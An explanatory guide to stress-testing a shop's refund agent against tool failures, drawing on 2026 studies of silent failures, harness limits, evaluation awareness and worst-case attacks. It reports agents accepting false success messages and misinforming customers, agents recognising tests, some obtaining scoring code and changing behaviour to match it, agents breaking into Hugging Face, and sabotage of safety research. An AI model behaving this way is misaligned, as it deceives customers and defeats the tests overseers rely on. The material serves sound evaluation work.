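Rabanser and colleagues checked the airline agents for four kinds of violation: making unauthorised changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting the customer get around a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common problem across the models. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The published results group violations only by type of rule and severity, so they do not show whether failed tools led to more violations.

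Their safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

Low-, medium- and high-severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a medium-severity violation in 10% of runs gets a safety score of 0.95, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 5%. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could obscure a rare disaster. The shop should also report each high-severity violation individually, since even the safety score doesn't distinguish between these two agents.

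### Explicit errors and silent failures

Capable agents often recover from temporary explicit errors. In ReliabilityBench they completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, and most models in the Princeton study lost little from a mixture of faults. Small models are less dependable, as the large losses in AgentRobustBench show. When an explicit error persists, agents seem to have trouble recognising that they should stop.

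When a tool fails silently, the agent sees no error to recover from. Tests by Iannillo and colleagues suggest this indirectly. Runs in which every tool returned corrupted but apparently successful results averaged 7.5 failed calls, compared with 4.2 in runs with permanent explicit errors. The pattern held in all three harnesses. The agents may have accepted the corrupted results and carried on, or found them confusing and searched for better ones. The AgentCheck results point more clearly to the first explanation, because every agent there did worst on the data failures.

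Some silent failures do little harm. Gupta's agents completed 78 of the 80 runs in which results were truncated, possibly because the missing part was often unnecessary. Gupta's recovery rates count only explicit errors, so ReAct's 38 recoveries out of 47 don't measure how often it noticed a truncated result. A high recovery rate in another test report may also leave out failures that the agent never detected.

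The evidence supports testing the two kinds of failure separately, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much more damage silent failures do, because the studies use different tasks and most mix several kinds of failure in one score. The shop can compare the two more fairly by running the same refund tasks twice, with the same delivery lookup timing out in the first run and returning yesterday's record in the second. In the second run, the tester should check whether the agent noticed the record's date before refusing the refund.

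## What the results can and cannot show

In the worked example, the shop's agent succeeded in 90% of runs at the measured tool failure rate and 84% at twice that rate. To predict from these results how the agent will do with real customers, the shop has to assume that the tasks resemble real requests, that the randomly drawn conditions resemble real ones, that the scoring is right, that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use, and that nothing important changes afterwards.

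Liu and colleagues define the error in this inference as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where π is the agent, ψₛ is its score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in real use. Before deployment the shop knows only ψₛ. If several assumptions fail slightly in the same direction, the gap can be large even though no single one looks badly wrong.

### Tasks and conditions

People who write test tasks tend to choose requests with a clear answer. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 business tasks and acknowledged that most needed only a few calls to a single system. Sampling requests from the shop's logs avoids this bias.

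OpenAI has tested a similar inference. Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and estimated how often it would misbehave. After the release, they measured the same rates in real traffic. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* puts the total at about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. According to the researchers' own post, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

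This is encouraging for tests built from real requests. But predicting a direction is easier than predicting a success rate, and a single response involves far fewer steps than a refund with ten tool calls. OpenAI also notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that public chat data still gave useful predictions, so a new shop without logs could start with that data.

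Randomised test conditions can have unrealistic proportions, such as half the customers being angry, or omit something entirely. Liu and colleagues cite a study of tool calls in several languages. When the request changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in Chinese values where the tool expected English. A test with only English-speaking customers would not reveal this problem at any tool failure rate.

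The shop can compare the test with its logs, one condition at a time, and then run a small pilot in which staff approve every refund before it is issued. With 200 pilot refunds and a success rate near 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a large gap between the simulation and real use.

### Scoring

A scorer can miss damage that it is not designed to detect. Bechard and colleagues' automatic checks confirmed that the requested change had happened, but not that the agent had changed nothing else. They audited the agents' changes separately and found few unintended ones. The shop can check for both requested and unintended changes by comparing its whole simulated database before and after each run.

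A scorer can also credit an agent with noticing a failure when the agent was only suspicious of tool results in general. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 is about 0.59. The shop can measure its own agent's false-alarm rate in the runs without injected failures.

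When a language model does the scoring, people need to read a sample of its verdicts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a language model to look for agents that sabotaged safety research. They read some of the conversations it had flagged, and all of the ones they read were false alarms. Reviewing is easier if the software stores each verdict with its evidence and any human correction, as the tool in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) does.

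### What the agent saw before it failed

Even a correct score can support the wrong explanation of why an agent failed. Suppose the payment service reports a successful refund but pays nothing, and the agent tells the customer that £30 is on its way. In one run, the agent never looked at the account. In another, it read the account, which showed no refund, and sent the same message anyway. Both runs have the same injected failure and the same outcome, but the agent had information that could expose the failure only in the second run.

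*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this difference arises. It injected four kinds of silent failure into the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench. Three altered a value that a tool returned: the date of a return flight, the type of payment, or the option chosen for an ordered item. The fourth blocked a change to a flight booking but returned a success message. Each kind had 30 cases, and in every case the agent could have found contradicting evidence with its ordinary tools before using the false information. Five models were tested over 1,191 runs in total, each only on the cases it had solved when no failure was injected.

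The main analysis of the false success message covers 141 runs. The agent relied on the message in 101 of them, or 72%. It had seen the unchanged booking before first using the false information in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 72% is a fair measure of how often the message misled agents, but only 17 runs show an agent relying on it despite contrary evidence.

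The models reached this result in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking in time in all 29 runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the booking again in its 30 runs and was misled every time, so those runs cannot show how it would treat contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra was misled in all 25 runs and usually discovered the truth after relying on the message.

An agent can miss an error even when it has seen the evidence. A false return date put the return flight before the outbound one, and both dates were in the same response. Agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs analysed.

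An agent that corrects itself after emailing the customer may still leave the customer with the wrong message, so a late correction does not mean that the agent prevented the error. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw the booking too late, they no longer endorsed the false claim by the end, but in 14 of the 17 runs where they had seen it in time, they still did.

To tell these cases apart, the shop needs to log:

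1. Every message and tool result that the model received, in order, with each result matched to its call.
2. When the false result reached the model.
3. When the model first received enough information to contradict it, if it ever did.
4. The first message or tool call that depended on the false result.
5. The agent's final claim and the true state of the accounts.

The simulated accounts belong in a separate log from what the agent saw, because the agent can't have ignored a fact that only the tester could see. If the agent never checked the account, the shop can make the harness check it after every payment. If the agent checked the account and carried on, that change alone won't help, and the shop may need clearer tool results or a different model.

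Automatic tools for analysing transcripts are so far poor at determining whether an agent was misled and where its mistake began. He, Dong and colleagues compared several with human judgements on 120 runs. Two of them identified misled agents fairly well but found the exact step where the mistake began in only about half the cases. One also flagged 16 of 20 agents that had not been misled, and the other flagged 16 of 30. The tools seem to detect that something is wrong in the run and then attribute it to the agent.

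### When the harness causes the failure

In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied failures caused by the harness's limits. They ran 21 combinations of model and settings on synthetic office tasks. They varied the number of tools on offer, the length of the task and the format of the data, but did not inject tool failures. They recorded what ended each failed run.

| What ended the run | Failed runs | Share |
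|---|---|---|
| Token budget or call limit for the run | 1,863 | 50.0% |
| Token limit for one response | 1,068 | 28.7% |
| Harness stopped because too few calls remained | 477 | 12.8% |
| Wrong conclusion | 204 | 5.5% |
| Broke another requirement | 113 | 3.0% |

Harness limits ended 91.5% of the 3,725 failures, or 78.7% if early stops are not counted. Some testers would blame the agent for those stops because it had wasted its calls. The 91.5% figure does not indicate how often production harnesses cut agents off, because each agent could make only two more calls than the shortest solution needed, and one group of very long tasks accounted for 896 of the failures.

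Xu, Dong and colleagues could show that the limit on a single response caused the failures. In the six combinations that ran into this limit most often, offering 128 tools instead of 8 lowered success by 43.7 percentage points. When they made the limit sixteen times larger, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. An ordinary failure label would have hidden this cause. The grader recorded 849 failures as "selection", which suggests that the agent chose the wrong tool, but the agent had made no call in any of them.

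Tool failures can use up a limit in the same way. Suppose the refund needs ten successful calls, the harness allows eleven, and failures are independent and brief. The agent runs out of calls before finishing if two or more of the eleven fail. This happens in 2.0% of runs at a failure rate of 2% and in 6.9% at 4%. Doubling the failure rate would therefore lower the shop's success rate by about 5 percentage points, even if the model handled every failure perfectly.

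The tester can check whether the limit caused the failures by repeating the failed runs with the same seeds and a higher limit. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) uses a similar check on its own failure labels. Repairing the stage labelled as the cause fixed 72.4% of the failed cases, leaving more than a quarter unfixed. If the higher limit removes the shop's loss, changing the model would be the wrong repair, but the loss still affects customers as long as the production harness keeps the low limit.

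### When tool failure is the wrong thing to stress

Bechard and colleagues looked at whether tool errors explained failed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used terminal commands to complete 73.6% of 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage IT requests. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of tool errors per call. The researchers conclude that the agent generally recovered from individual errors and that tasks failed because it could not make progress.

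Many of the errors in this comparison probably came from the agent itself, such as requests to addresses that did not exist, so they are weak evidence about outages. The error count also leaves out silent failures. In ten of the tasks, the agent had to act as another user. It found what looked like the right address and received a response that signalled success, but nothing had changed, and it failed all ten tasks.

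Missing tools reduced task completion far more than tool errors did. The same model completed only 11.5% of the tasks when it had a fixed set of 83 tools, because many tasks needed something those tools could not do. Doubling their failure rate would have revealed very little, since most runs would have failed anyway.

The runs without injected failures show how often a shop's agent fails for reasons other than its tools. Here the agent fails 7% of the time when every tool works, and tool failures at the real rate add another 3 points. Perfect tools would remove at most those 3 points, so the shop should probably work on the 7% first. An exception is a tool failure that does more harm than an ordinary failed task, such as a lost confirmation that leads to a second payment.

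### Whether the agent can tell that it is in a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes it is serving a customer. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of six models. Its accuracy score was above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that it affects their behaviour.

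An agent may be able to tell that it is being tested when its tools and users are simulated. Souly and colleagues found that Petri, a program in which one language model invents the users and tool results for another, could produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They built a more realistic version based on a real coding harness and tested it on tasks in which models could sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

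Simulations of ordinary coding tasks were harder to recognise. When models tried to tell them from real coding sessions, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. A refund is also an ordinary task, so a careful simulation of one may be equally hard to recognise.

Using the real harness and tool descriptions helps make a test more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs the model in its actual coding harness and intercepts the traffic, much as a failure injector does. It also has the model under test criticise each simulated message so that the software can improve it. According to the accompanying post, *Improving Audit Realism with Inference Time Compute*, models still chose the simulation as the real conversation less than half the time. The post also notes that counting suspicious remarks gives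 only a lower limit on how often models suspect a test, because a model may not voice its suspicion.

None of this work injected random tool failures. The closest evidence is from *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the conditions under which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its tasks were impossible because a file or an internet connection was missing throughout the run. Agents often remarked that the task seemed to be a test, most commonly of whether they would make up the missing data. In one set-up, some agents obtained the scoring code and changed their behaviour to match what they thought it rewarded.

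An agent may suspect that it is being tested if a tool never works. A single timeout in ten calls is probably a poor clue, because that also happens in ordinary use. The agent is more likely to recognise injected failures if every outage ends after exactly five calls or the error messages carry the wrong date. Suspicion may also build up during a long session, as it did in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), although that study ran each item only once per character.

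The shop can count how often the agent says it suspects a test at each failure rate. If these remarks become more common at the doubled rate, suspicion may account for some of the drop in performance. The shop can also show a model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, each with a timeout, and ask which is from the test.

The tester cannot simply adjust the results for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the effect of suspicion varies. The post on audit realism cites evidence that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of a test, and that some other models misbehave less. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, using real prompts, tools and code raised the share of simulations that passed as real from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated.

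### Changes after the test

The result describes one version of the agent, tested with one set of tools. The provider may update the model, the payment company may reword an error message, and customers may learn which complaints get a quick refund. The shop can ask for a version of the model that won't change, and repeat the test with the same random seeds after each change elsewhere. It should also keep comparing the real success rate with the 90% the test predicted.

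An agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour between tasks without anyone modifying it. When Bechard and colleagues let their agent save what it had learned from earlier tasks, its success on ServiceNow rose by 3.4 points and its cost fell by 43.7%. But notes could also do harm. If the refund tool has an outage on Monday, the agent might record that the tool does not work and send every customer to staff on Tuesday. A stress test that starts each run with an empty memory would not show this harm.

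### Beyond twice the failure rate

The shop's success rates were measured at too few tool failure rates to show how they would change at higher ones. A straight line through the results at the real failure rate and at double that rate predicts 66% success at five times the real rate. A parabola that also passes through the 93% success rate with no tool failures predicts 48%. The data give no reason to prefer either prediction, and a limit in the harness could make both far too high.

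ToolBottleneckBench shows how extrapolation can fail, although its example involves longer tasks rather than more tool failures. Average success fell from 91.2% to 87.5% to 85.0% as the number of calls a task needed rose from 2 to 6 to 14. A straight line through the last two points predicts 80% success at 30 calls, but actual success was 0.0%, mostly because the agents had used up their budget of 128,000 tokens.

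The shop should therefore make no claims about failure rates above those it has tested.

Independent failures also don't represent a shared outage. Suppose the payment service and the order database each fail 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.04% of the time, or 0.16% when both rates double. If they run on the same cloud service and fail only when it does, both are down 2% of the time. The doubled test then contains less than a tenth as many joint failures as real life, and joint failures are the ones that leave an agent unable to check whether a refund went through.

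A shared outage also affects many customers at once. With failure rates doubled, the agent hands 11% of cases to staff, which they can manage if the cases arrive evenly over the day. In an outage, it might hand over every case for two hours. Hundreds of agents retrying together can slow a service's recovery, and a test that runs one agent at a time cannot reproduce this. The shop can simulate an outage separately by running many agents at once and making every tool that depends on one supplier fail together.

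### Harm too rare to see

Suppose the shop fixes its duplicate payments and then sees none in 400 new runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) = 0.75%

For larger tests, this bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs. In a deployment of a million runs, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 7,500 duplicate payments, or £225,000 at £30 each. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million runs without a duplicate.

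The bound is weaker if several runs use the same task. At the extreme, if all ten runs of each of the 40 tasks always have the same outcome, it rises to 7.2%. The correct bound usually lies between the original figure and 7.2%.

The shop can get a tighter bound by deliberately causing lost confirmations. In the earlier example, the payment service fails on 2% of calls and a quarter of those failures are lost confirmations, so about 0.5% of refunds lose their confirmation. Suppose the tester loses the confirmation in each of 300 independent runs and the agent never pays twice. The chance of a duplicate after a lost confirmation is then below about 1%, so the overall rate is at most 0.005%, or 50 in a million. This is 150 times lower than the bound from 400 random runs. But it covers only duplicates that follow a lost confirmation, and it depends on the shop having measured the 0.5% correctly.

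### An attacker chooses the worst case

A random test estimates the average harm over all conditions:

Σ P(c) h(c)

where P(c) is how often condition c occurs and h(c) is the chance of harm when it does. An attacker who can control the conditions looks for the c with the largest h(c), and P(c) no longer matters. If a flaw always causes a double payment but its trigger comes up in one run in 10,000, a random test of 400 runs has a 96% chance of missing it.

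An attacker can also keep trying. If an attempt succeeds once in a thousand times, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is 63%. In the post on audit realism, an auditing program that could go back and try different approaches usually tried eight or nine per conversation. The worst of these showed more concerning behaviour than the program's single-attempt conversations, which were more realistic and had a similar cost.

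The AgentCheck results suggested that handling ordinary failures and resisting attacks may also be separate abilities. The same question arises for software that monitors agents. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a detector trained on ordinary tool errors still works when someone has planted instructions in a tool's output. To test for fraud, the shop needs people or programs that search for ways to get paid twice.

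### What the test does establish

The method works best for comparing two versions of an agent under the same random draws. Simulated customers who are too helpful usually make both versions look better, so much of this error cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses the same principle to measure the effect of an injected error against a clean run of the same task. The error does not cancel if the simulation favours one version. For example, if simulated customers always volunteer their order number, a version that never asks for it is not penalised.

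One SSCBench experiment shows how informative such a comparison can be. He, Dong and colleagues took 115 runs with the false success message and removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the booking. Without the cue, agents reread it in 18 runs instead of 61, and the message misled them in all 115 instead of 76. All 39 runs whose outcome changed got worse, which is very unlikely to be chance. This gives a company choosing between the two interfaces a clear reason to keep the cue, but it doesn't show how often airlines' agents believe false messages.

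The test can also find defects that engineers can reproduce. Suppose the agent pays twice in one run. The tester replays the same persona, wording and failures ten more times, and the agent pays twice in eight of them. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 49% to 94%, so the defect is real and common under those conditions. That conclusion holds even if the simulated customer is unrealistic, provided that a real customer and payment service could produce the same sequence of events. After a repair, engineers can rerun the same seeds to check whether the defect has gone.

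The test gives a lower bound on how fragile the agent is. A confirmed double payment proves that the agent can make one, but an agent that passes every test may still fail under conditions the tester never drew. If success falls to 60% with one persona, and new runs confirm the figure, the agent's worst-case success rate is at most about 60% and may be much lower.
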